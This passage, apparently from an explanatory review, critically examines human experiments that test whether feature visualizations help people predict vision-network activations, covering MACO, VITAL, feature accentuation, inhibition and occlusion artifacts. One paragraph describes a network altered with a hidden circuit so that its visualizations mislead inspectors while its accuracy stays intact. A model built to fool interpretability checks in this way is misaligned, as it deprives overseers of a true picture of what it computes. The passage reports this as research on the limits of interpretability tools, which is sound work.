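Both MACO gains have a standard error of 0.13, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. MACO also beat the 2017 method, by 0.43 with the mask and 0.66 without it. This comparison is the best evidence that a better visualization method can improve people's predictions, because all the groups did the same task with the same photographs. People did slightly better without the mask, though the difference was not significant.

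The standard errors may be too small for conclusions about other categories. The statistical model allows some categories to be harder than others, but it assumes that a visualization helps equally with all of them. If MACO helps a lot with broccoli and hardly at all with muzzles, another choice of 19 categories could give a noticeably different average.

### Did the 2017 method do worse than in 2021?

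Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and the 2017 method does not. The second half of that conclusion is too strong. They don't list the 2017 method's gain over the control group, but it follows from the other results:

$$0.69 - 0.43 = 0.92 - 0.66 = 0.26$$

If this gain has about the same standard error as the others, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Fel and colleagues found no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, the result would be borderline significant.

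It also agrees well with the 2021 experiment, in which Zimmermann and colleagues found 60% accuracy without visualizations. With the same method, accuracy was 67% according to their main text and 68% according to their abstract. In log-odds, the gain to 67% is:

$$\log\frac{0.67}{0.33} - \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.71 - 0.41 = 0.30$$

The gain is 0.35 with the abstract's 68%, and the margin of error is about 0.2 in both cases. The two experiments therefore gave similar estimates for the 2017 method, even though only one gain was statistically significant. Their results don't conflict, and they don't show that the method stopped working on newer networks.

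The close match is partly luck, because the experiments used different networks, layers, patch placements and numbers of reference images. Also, the 2021 figure comes from averages over everyone, while the 2023 figures describe the gain for a given person and category, which tends to be larger. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 73% on one category and from 88% to 95% on another. Each is a log-odds gain of about 1, but the average accuracy rises from 69% to 84%, a log-odds gain of only about 0.87. This difference is too small to explain why MACO's gains are two to three times as large as the 2021 gain.

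### Harder networks or harder guessing?

People were less accurate for ViT than for ResNet50 (by 0.49 in log-odds) or VGG16 (by 0.35). Fel and colleagues describe ViT as the hardest network to interpret, but these figures include the control group, who saw no visualizations. ViT's activations may simply have been harder to guess, for example because they depended less on the most obvious part of the photograph.

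Finding out whether visualizations help less with ViT requires comparing the gain over the control group separately for each network. Fel and colleagues fit a statistical model that allowed the gain to differ between networks and a simpler one that assumed the same gain for all of them. The two models practically tied on a standard measure of fit where lower is better, with 11,482 for the first and 11,481 for the simpler one, and the researchers chose the simpler model. The experiment therefore shows that MACO helped on average across the three networks, but not that it helped as much with ViT as with VGG16.

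### Is recognizing the category enough?

Every unit in the 2023 experiment represents a named category. A participant who recognizes broccoli in a visualization can choose the copy of the photograph where more of the broccoli is visible. Showing participants the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much, but no group saw only the name.

MACO may therefore have beaten the 2017 method because its pictures are easier to recognize. Fel and colleagues found some support for this when they made images for 500 categories with each method and had other networks classify them. For images made from a ResNet, VGG16 correctly classified 90% of MACO's images and 20% of the 2017 method's. For images made from ViT, the figures were 50% and 30%.

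Recognizable pictures are useful, but in this case they show something the researchers already knew, because a network's designers decide which output unit stands for broccoli. Researchers most need visualizations for the many middle-layer units that have no simple name, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested units of this kind.

The category name alone would not have been enough on every trial. Fel and colleagues sometimes put the second patch on a different part of the same object, so a participant might have to decide whether a peacock's head or its tail affects the network's response more. They don't report separate results for these trials. If MACO's advantage were as large on these trials as on the others, that would be much better evidence that its images show what the unit responds to and not just which category it stands for.

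The MACO experiment had no natural-exemplar group, which is an equally serious gap. In 2021, photographs helped as much as the 2017 method. They might help even more for output units, since nine photographs of llamas make the category obvious. MACO's lead over the 2017 method therefore doesn't show that it would help more than photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that photographs were more useful than feature visualizations, and recommend using visualizations alongside other methods.

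### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it produces inside the network are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of making the unit's activation as high as possible. For a middle-layer unit, the method uses cropped pieces of photographs that activate the unit strongly.

The argument that visualizations show causes assumes that a detail appears in the picture only if it raises the activation. That should be true of ordinary activation maximization, but VITAL copies the statistics of photographs, so it could also copy grass that merely tends to appear behind the animals a unit responds to. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues weight the activations by an estimate of how much each one contributes to the unit's response. In their examples this removes much of the background, but how well it works depends on the estimate's accuracy.

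They also found that the older methods, which are meant to produce images that strongly activate a unit, can fail to do so. For 90 middle-layer units of ResNet50, they compared each method's images with the 50 photographs that activate the unit most. Images from the 2017 method and from MACO activated the units less than the photographs did, while VITAL's activated them slightly more. On InceptionV1, the 2017 method's images had activated units far more than natural images did.

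However, developers may not get the best possible results from a competitor's method. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, ResNet50 itself classified only 29% of its MACO images correctly, and CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, classified 13% correctly. These scores are far below the 90% that Fel and colleagues reported for VGG16. The two teams used different versions of ResNet and different classifiers, which could explain part of the gap.

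Görgün and colleagues ran two studies with people. In the larger one, 58 participants rated how well the images fitted a word or a set of photographs, and described some images in their own words. VITAL did best, which shows that people recognize its images but doesn't show that they can predict anything from them. VITAL also had an advantage when people compared its images with photographs that strongly activate the unit, because it uses such photographs to make the images.

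The other study used questions about occlusions. Its 42 participants answered questions about four output units and nine randomly chosen middle-layer units of ResNet50. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, can make images only for output units. The percentages imply 42 answers per method for the output units and 126 for the middle-layer units, which gives the counts in brackets:

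| Method | Output units | Middle-layer units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% (42) | 95.2% (120) |
| DeepInversion | 100% (42) | not tested |
| MACO | 92.9% (39) | 88.9% (112) |
| 2017 method | 90.5% (38) | 87.3% (110) |

VITAL came first or joint first in both columns, and people were also more confident with it. But it led MACO by three answers for the output units and eight for the middle-layer units. The eight-answer lead is about six percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven. The true margin of error is probably larger, because each person gave several answers and there were only nine units. Görgün and colleagues report no significance tests.

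The questions were probably also easy, since people using the 2017 method scored 87% on middle-layer units in this study, compared with 67% or 68% in 2021. Görgün and colleagues had no group without visualizations, so nobody knows how much of the 87% comes from guessing. They write that they followed the procedures of both Zimmermann and colleagues and Fel and colleagues. These two studies placed the second patch differently, and Görgün and colleagues don't specify which placement they used. When Fel and colleagues used the 2021 placement with output units, people scored 83% without any help.

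The study is also too small to show whether MACO's lead over the 2017 method holds for middle-layer units. MACO was ahead by two answers out of 126, or about 0.15 in log-odds. With so few wrong answers, the margin of error is about 0.8, so the result is compatible with both no advantage and the advantage Fel and colleagues found.

Comparing VITAL's images with natural exemplars would be especially informative because its images summarize a set of photographs that researchers could show people instead. If people predicted just as well from the photographs, the synthetic images would add nothing to their predictions.

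### Feature accentuation

The methods above produce images that represent a unit in general. A researcher may instead want to know why a unit responded to one particular photograph, especially if that photograph looks nothing like the unit's usual ones. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method for this. It starts from the photograph instead of from noise, and exaggerates whatever the unit responds to in it:

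$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda \, \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \rVert \,\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations in an early layer. The penalty grows as the new image's early activations move away from the original's. If $\lambda$ is too small, new objects appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes.

The method can mislead people when the photograph doesn't contain what the unit responds to. In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to increase the response of a school bus unit. The picture changed so much that a viewer could wrongly conclude the network had detected something like a bus in the original. The researchers therefore recommend showing the changes only in areas that already contributed to the unit's response.

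They tested the method on 50 randomly chosen units from mixed4e, one of the layers in the 2021 experiment. Here a unit's activation is its response at one position, not the average over the image. For each unit, they picked a target piece of a photograph that activated the unit strongly but was as different as possible from the piece that activated it most. Participants chose which of two other pieces would activate the unit more. Both were about equally similar to the target as measured inside the network, but one activated the unit strongly and the other did not activate it at all.

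The participants therefore chose between different images, not two occluded copies of the same image, which makes this a matching task. It is harder than the usual matching task because the wrong answer also resembles the target.

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 17 |
| Most activating piece of a photograph | 97 | 55.9% | 14 |
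| Accentuated target | 98 | 58.4% | 22 |

The groups add up to 293 people, but the paper gives the total as 298. The last column adds up to more than 50, presumably because of ties.

People without an explanation scored almost exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing, so accentuation added about eight points, or 0.33 in log-odds. This is close to the gains for the 2017 method in the occlusion task, though the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. People still got many answers wrong in both tasks.

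Accentuation scored 2.5 points higher than the natural image, which the researchers report as a significant difference (p = 0.021). The standard errors they give for each score, about five points, probably describe one unit rather than the average over 50, because about 98 answers to a single question would produce errors of that size. If every participant judged all 50 units, the standard error of each average would be below one point, so a lead of 2.5 points could well be significant despite the larger errors reported.

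It is less clear that the accentuation caused the lead. The researchers chose each target to be unlike the unit's most activating image, and chose both answers to be like the target. People who saw the accentuated target therefore had a relevant explanation, while people who saw the natural image had one that the researchers had selected to be a poor guide. No group saw the unaltered target as its explanation. If such a group had also scored 58%, the benefit would have come from seeing a relevant photograph rather than from the accentuation.

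The natural-image group also saw only one image. In Borowski and colleagues' matching experiments, people did considerably better with nine strongly and nine weakly activating natural images than with one. With a varied set of natural images, the group might well have closed the 2.5-point gap, particularly if some had resembled the target.

### Work from 2026

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the occlusion task with people. The closest are Colin and colleagues' clicking task, which used MACO images as feature visualizations, and the matching task that Gu and colleagues gave to an AI model.

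Some developers of new methods don't test people's predictions. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) presents a method for visualizing sparse autoencoder features in Stable Diffusion, a network that generates pictures from text. The researchers made five images for each feature and judged them by eye, alongside dataset images and pictures generated with the feature strengthened, because, they write, "there is still no accepted metric for human interpretability." The occlusion task had existed for five years by then, although it would need some adapting for a network that generates pictures instead of classifying them.

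## Does the small gain come from the images, the people or the test?

The seven-point gain from feature visualizations in 2021 has three possible explanations. The images may lack the information the task requires, people may fail to read the information in them, or the test may be too insensitive to detect what people learned. The second explanation has the weakest support, because two experts scored barely higher than the crowd. We have good reasons to think that the images leave out something important and that the test reduces the measured gain, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

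### What a maximum leaves out

Suppose two units respond to dogs' eyes and snouts. Let $e$ and $s$ be numbers from 0 to 1 that describe how much of the eye and the snout a picture shows:

$$a_{\text{eye}} = 3e + s, \qquad a_{\text{snout}} = e + 3s$$

Both units reach their highest activation, 4, on a picture that shows the whole eye and the whole snout, so they have the same feature visualization. Both also have their lowest activation, 0, on a picture that shows neither. But they react differently when someone covers one part:

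| What the patch covers | Eye-weighted unit | Snout-weighted unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Eye | 1 | 3 |
| Snout | 3 | 1 |

A participant who has only the shared visualization will give the same answer for both units and get one of the two right, which is no better than guessing. The visualization correctly shows two things that activate the units, but not how much each one matters.

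Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They consider a person who knows which pictures give a unit's highest and lowest activations, knows both values, and has a fixed method for predicting the unit's other activations from these four facts. For any such unit, another could exist that matches all four facts but for which the person's predictions would be badly wrong. On some picture, the person could not even tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general and for functions that only rise as their inputs rise, like the two in the example.

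The proof is about the worst case. It doesn't show that trained networks contain many units that people would confuse in this way, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The theorem is therefore consistent with people beating chance on real units.

Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument also applies to natural exemplars, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ elsewhere. This could help explain why photographs and feature visualizations did equally well in the occlusion task. Both kinds of image show the unit close to its highest activation, but not how its response changes when part of the picture is covered.

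### A constraint can restore the information

The example depends on the eye and the snout both being able to be fully visible at once. Suppose instead that $e^2 + s^2 = 1$, so that showing more of one part means showing less of the other. The best picture for the eye-weighted unit then has $e = 0.95$ and $s = 0.32$, and the best picture for the snout-weighted unit has $e = 0.32$ and $s = 0.95$. The two visualizations now differ, and each shows which part matters more to its unit.

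*Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) defines feature visualization with such a budget, fixing the sum of the squared pixel values. With this constraint, the best picture for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that regularization could make such simple functions predictable.

A penalty can have the same effect if it is strong enough. If the computer maximizes $a - \lambda(e^2 + s^2)$ with $\lambda = 0.5$, both parts are fully visible for both units. With $\lambda = 1$, the eye-weighted unit's picture shows the whole eye and half of the snout. Regularization can therefore add information about causes as well as obscure it. MACO may benefit from this, since its fixed wave strengths limit the total contrast in a picture, so more contrast in one detail leaves less for the others. Fel and colleagues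 did not test that idea. The match between picture and weights also doesn't hold for deeper units, whose responses are not simple weighted sums.

The nine visualizations that participants saw in 2021 probably also contained more information than a single maximum, because they were optimized partly to differ from one another. For the eye-weighted unit, leaving out the snout lowers the response by 1, while leaving out the eye lowers it by 3. A participant might therefore notice that the eye appears more consistently. But optimizing for differences can also introduce unrelated details, so this clue isn't reliable.

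The blurred photographs are the best evidence that missing information doesn't fully explain the small gain. Their sharp patches mark the region that keeps the unit most active, so they should have helped more than the other images if people mainly needed to know which part mattered. People who saw them scored only 66%, although the blur may have made the photographs harder to recognize.

### Are synthetic images too unlike photographs?

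A feature visualization might also mislead people if the network processes it differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with visualizations for ten of InceptionV1's output units. They passed the visualizations through the network and compared each layer's activations with those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, for example, a synthetic cat and a photograph of a pizza produced activations about equally different from those for a photograph of a cat. The similarity rose only in the last third.

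Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why people predicted better from photographs in earlier experiments. That is plausible for the matching task, but it doesn't explain the small gain in the occlusion task, where natural exemplars helped no more than the visualizations did, even though the network processes them like any other photographs. The check also covers only output units, whereas the 2021 experiment used units from the middle of the network.

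They also showed that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to how the unit responds to ordinary images. They added a small circuit that detects synthetic images to InceptionV1, which made its output units produce visualizations of the wrong categories, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody had tampered with the network in the 2021 experiment, so this result doesn't show that the same mismatch occurred there.

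If visualizations describe simple units better than complicated ones, people should do better on units whose response is closer to a weighted sum. Geirhos and colleagues found some support for this in 84 units of InceptionV1. They started from photographs that strongly activate a unit, adjusted them to raise its activation further, and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People were less accurate in a matching task on units with sharper turns at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36). The correlation weakened when later steps were included, and accuracy was unrelated to how far the whole path departed from a straight line (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the one clear correlation is less convincing because there were several measures to choose from.

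### Can people work out what suppresses a unit?

Covering part of a photograph can also raise a unit's activation, if that part was suppressing it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) finds that such units are common. A unit can behave this way if it has, for example, a negative weight from a snout detector and another input that normally keeps it active. In one of the paper's examples, the score for the category "Irish setter" can rise because the snouts of other breeds are absent.

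Ordinary feature visualization cannot show such a snout, because adding it would lower the activation. Hesse and colleagues therefore propose making a second image that minimizes the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already made such images in 2017, but the participants in the occlusion task did not see any.

This gap probably mattered less in 2021 than it might seem. Suppose a unit computes $3e - 2c$, where $e$ is the visibility of a dog's eye and $c$ is the visibility of its collar. On a photograph that shows both, the activation is 1. Covering the eye lowers it to −2, and covering the collar raises it to 3. The feature visualization shows an eye and no collar, but that is enough to tell that the copy with the eye still visible has the higher activation. One of the two patches always sits where it lowers the activation most, so knowing what excites the unit will often give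 the right answer. Someone who had to predict whether a patch over the collar raises or lowers the activation would also need to know that the collar suppresses the unit.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can infer what suppresses a unit from what excites it. They chose 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1: the first, one in the middle and one near the end. Each feature was a direction in the layer's activity, found by grouping similar activation patterns, rather than a single channel.

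In each trial, each of the 48 participants saw six pieces of photographs that strongly excite a feature. They then picked from nine new pieces, first the one they thought would excite the feature most, then the one they thought would suppress it most. The other seven pieces were distractors that affected the feature only modestly but activated the layer strongly overall, so that they would look as substantial as the two correct answers. Participants could not pick the same piece twice, so a guess at the suppressing piece had a one-in-eight chance of being right. They learned the correct answers after every trial.

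People were good at finding the exciting piece in all three layers. They found the suppressing piece significantly more often in the first layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001). In the first layer, the suppressing image is often the exciting one with its colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In later layers, the two seem to have no visible relationship, so people can't work out one from the other.

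This is good evidence that pictures of what excites a deep feature don't tell people what suppresses it. However, the explanations were natural images, so the experiment doesn't show whether synthetic ones would be better or worse. Participants also had to identify a whole image that suppresses the feature, rather than predict the effect of removing something from an image. Hamblin and colleagues argue that the most suppressing images may be the wrong ones to study. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so a very negative activation has the same effect on later layers as a slightly negative one. They think suppression matters most in images that both excite and suppress a feature. For example, a negative weight can stop a banana detector from responding to a duck's bill.

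### Can people read the images?

The two experts gained about as much from feature visualizations as the crowd did, which is the main reason to doubt that the gain was small because people lacked skill. But knowing how an experiment works is different from having practised on thousands of units. Nobody has trained people on feature visualizations for weeks and then given them the occlusion task.

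Low agreement between participants is harder to interpret. It could mean that each person saw something different in a strange picture, or that the picture left the answer open, as it does for the eye-weighted and snout-weighted units, and people guessed. The size of the agreement helps a little to tell these explanations apart. If all the participants had known the same third of the answers and guessed the rest, any two would have agreed on two-thirds of the trials. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.33 if chance agreement is 1/2, or 0.25 if it is 5/9, as people's accuracy implies. The actual value was only 0.14, so different people must have got different trials right, which suggests that they didn't all take the same information from the same images.

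Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the higher agreement with natural images to familiarity. Unfamiliarity can't be the general reason for the small gains, because familiar photographs produced the same gain, but it could explain why the two kinds of image helped equally. If feature visualizations contain better information about causes but people can use less of it, the two effects might roughly cancel out. The larger gain from MACO fits this explanation, since its images were also easier to recognize, though they represented named categories.

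### How the test shrinks a gain

On some trials, even a perfect explanation may not help anyone choose. Let $u$ be the share of such trials and $g$ the gain in accuracy on the rest. The gain that researchers observe is then:

$$g_{\text{observed}} = (1 - u)\, g$$

If a quarter of the trials were unanswerable, the observed gain of seven points would mean a gain of about nine points on the others, and if half were, it would mean 14. Differences between explanations would be larger on the answerable trials by the same proportion. The experiment could not distinguish feature visualizations from natural exemplars if they differed by less than about five points, which would correspond to ten points on the answerable trials if half were unanswerable.

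Small activation differences are one likely source of such trials. If covering two parts of a photograph lowers the activation by nearly the same amount, someone who knows what the unit responds to still can't tell which copy activates it more. For some photographs, even the largest difference the patch could produce was small, as expected when an even texture fills the picture.

Overlapping patches can make the choice harder still. Each patch is 40% as wide as the picture, so two patches placed at random would overlap about 79% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the positions were not random and the patch that does the least damage usually needs to avoid the place where a patch does the most. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that overlaps occur but don't report how often. When two patches overlap, the copies differ only where one patch covers the picture and the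 other doesn't, so a participant may have to compare two narrow strips.

Units that respond to several unrelated things cause a different problem. If the reference images show both cats and cars and the query photograph shows a car, only some of the references are useful. Participants have to work out which ones, and those who focus on the cats may look for fur-like texture in the photograph of the car.

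The test's format also limits what it can detect. Participants only chose between two ready-made patches, so someone with exact knowledge of the unit and someone with a rough idea will often make the same choice. If people could place the patch themselves, as they choose their own spot in the click task, exact knowledge would produce a larger drop in activation.

The experiment covered only 18 units from one old network, so its result is less certain for other units and networks. But this limitation doesn't explain why people gained so little on these 18.

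Some evidence suggests that the format can detect larger gains. In the 2023 experiment, MACO at least doubled the odds of a correct answer in a two-patch task. The units in that experiment were easier to name, but the result shows that the format doesn't always hide an explanation's value. The 2021 test was therefore probably insensitive but still informative.

### What the square does to the network

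In an occlusion test, the coloured square is supposed to affect the network only by removing information. But it also adds a new object to the picture, with four straight edges and four corners, and some units respond to edges and corners. If the square excites the unit, the correct answer may depend on something that no reference image could have shown.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the occluded photographs were too unnatural by comparing the network's five highest-scoring categories before and after the occlusion. The two sets shared at least one category for 97.8% of the images. Two random sets of five categories out of 1,000 would do so only about 2.5% of the time, so the network still recognized much of what was in the pictures.

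The control doesn't show that the unit was unaffected by the square. The five categories come from the end of the network, while the tested units are in the middle, and an artifact can change one channel a lot without changing the final categories much. An overlap is also a lenient standard, since the top category could change while another stays in the list.

Searching for the best position makes artifacts more likely to matter. The computer chose the position with the highest activation out of about 18,000, which favours positions where the patch happens to raise the activation. A simple check would be to count how often the correct copy activated the unit more than the intact photograph did. In those cases, the patch must have either hidden something that suppressed the unit or excited the unit directly. Repeating the search with a patch of a different colour would help distinguish these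 two explanations.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues show how large such effects can be. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the altered images to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they covered more of each picture, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern the patches made. It often changed its prediction even when they covered the least important regions first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, its predictions had little to do with what the picture showed.

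These results are compatible with the 97.8%. One square in the average colour of the area it covers changes a picture much less than many scattered black squares do, and it covers 16% of the picture instead of 25%. Jain and colleagues also looked at the single top category, which changes more easily than a list of five. But they got similar results with other colours, sizes and shapes, so using a less disruptive patch probably reduces the problem without removing it. The fill colour also affected LIME, a method that finds important regions by hiding parts of a picture. When they used eight different colours, its explanations of ResNet-50 agreed hardly more than random ones would.

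Vision transformers offer a cleaner way to hide part of a picture. They process each tile as a separate item, called a token, so an experimenter can leave out the tokens for that part instead of painting over it. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small vision transformer usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the picture. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), ResNet-50 classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball and a masked corgi as a doormat, while transformers that skipped the masked tokens still classified both correctly.

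The transformer gives this benefit only when the tokens are dropped. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans and gave them to a vision transformer trained to detect tumours. In one case, the network's answer changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still fully visible. They reduced this bias by adding a simple correction to the network's final scores, and reduced it further by fitting a separate correction for each share of the picture covered. This correction would not directly help with an occlusion test on middle-layer units, because it leaves their activations unchanged.

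Zimmermann and colleagues' other control was the low overlap in labels between query and reference photographs. This makes it less likely that people matched photographs by label, but they could still have matched them by broader category or by a second object that the label doesn't mention. The control also has no bearing on whether the square distorts the activation or on how people used the synthetic images.

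### When the active area is not the cause

In newer networks such as vision transformers, a feature can be active far from the part of the image that makes it active. Each layer of a vision transformer can pass information between any two tiles, whereas a convolutional layer combines information from nearby positions. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) examine the consequences in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, using 500 million image tiles from ImageNet.

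One of their features, which they call "Despair", is most active on a tile that shows only the floor in the background. It responds when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together elsewhere in the picture. A person who looked only at the most active tile would conclude that the feature had something to do with floors.

To find the causes of the feature's activation on a tile, Han and colleagues trace it back through the network to the photograph, dividing the credit among the earlier activations that contributed to it. They check the result with an *insertion test*. They add tiles from the photograph to a blank image in order of supposed importance and measure how quickly the feature's activation returns. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so an ordering that puts the real causes first should score higher.

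Ordering the tiles by traced contribution did much better than ordering them by activation across the layers tested. It also helped a little for features that are active in the same place as their cause. Of four ways to calculate the contributions, AttnLRP, the one designed for transformers, did best.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, few features were active away from their cause, and those few were all active on a special token that stands for the whole picture. The share active away from their cause was highest in layer 22, at about 14%, so even there most features were active near their cause. With 100 features, the 14% figure has a margin of error of about seven points, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgments were subjective.

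The insertion test shows the network a few tiles on a blank background. This looks even less like a natural photograph than an image partly covered by a grey square, so part of the recovered activation may come from the strange input. The insertion test can also give different results from an occlusion test, because it measures whether a set of tiles is enough to activate the feature, while occlusion measures how much the feature depends on one part when everything else is present. For "Despair", adding the pills might not activate the feature until the face is added too, but covering the pills in the full photograph could remove the whole activation.

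The answer key of an occlusion test is still correct for a newer network. The computer runs the network on both copies and measures the activations, so the result includes the effect of covering the pills even if the activation appears in the part of the picture showing the floor. Activation maps could mislead, though, if researchers use them to choose where the patches go or show them to participants as the explanation. A patch over the most active tile might cover nothing important, and a highlighted tile might direct participants to the wrong part of the picture.

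The second patch is also hard to place when a feature needs two things at once. If one patch covers the pills and the other covers the face, both copies may lose nearly all of the activation, so a person's choice between them is weak evidence of whether they understand the feature. If the second patch covers the background, the question has a clear answer, but people may be able to guess it without any explanation.
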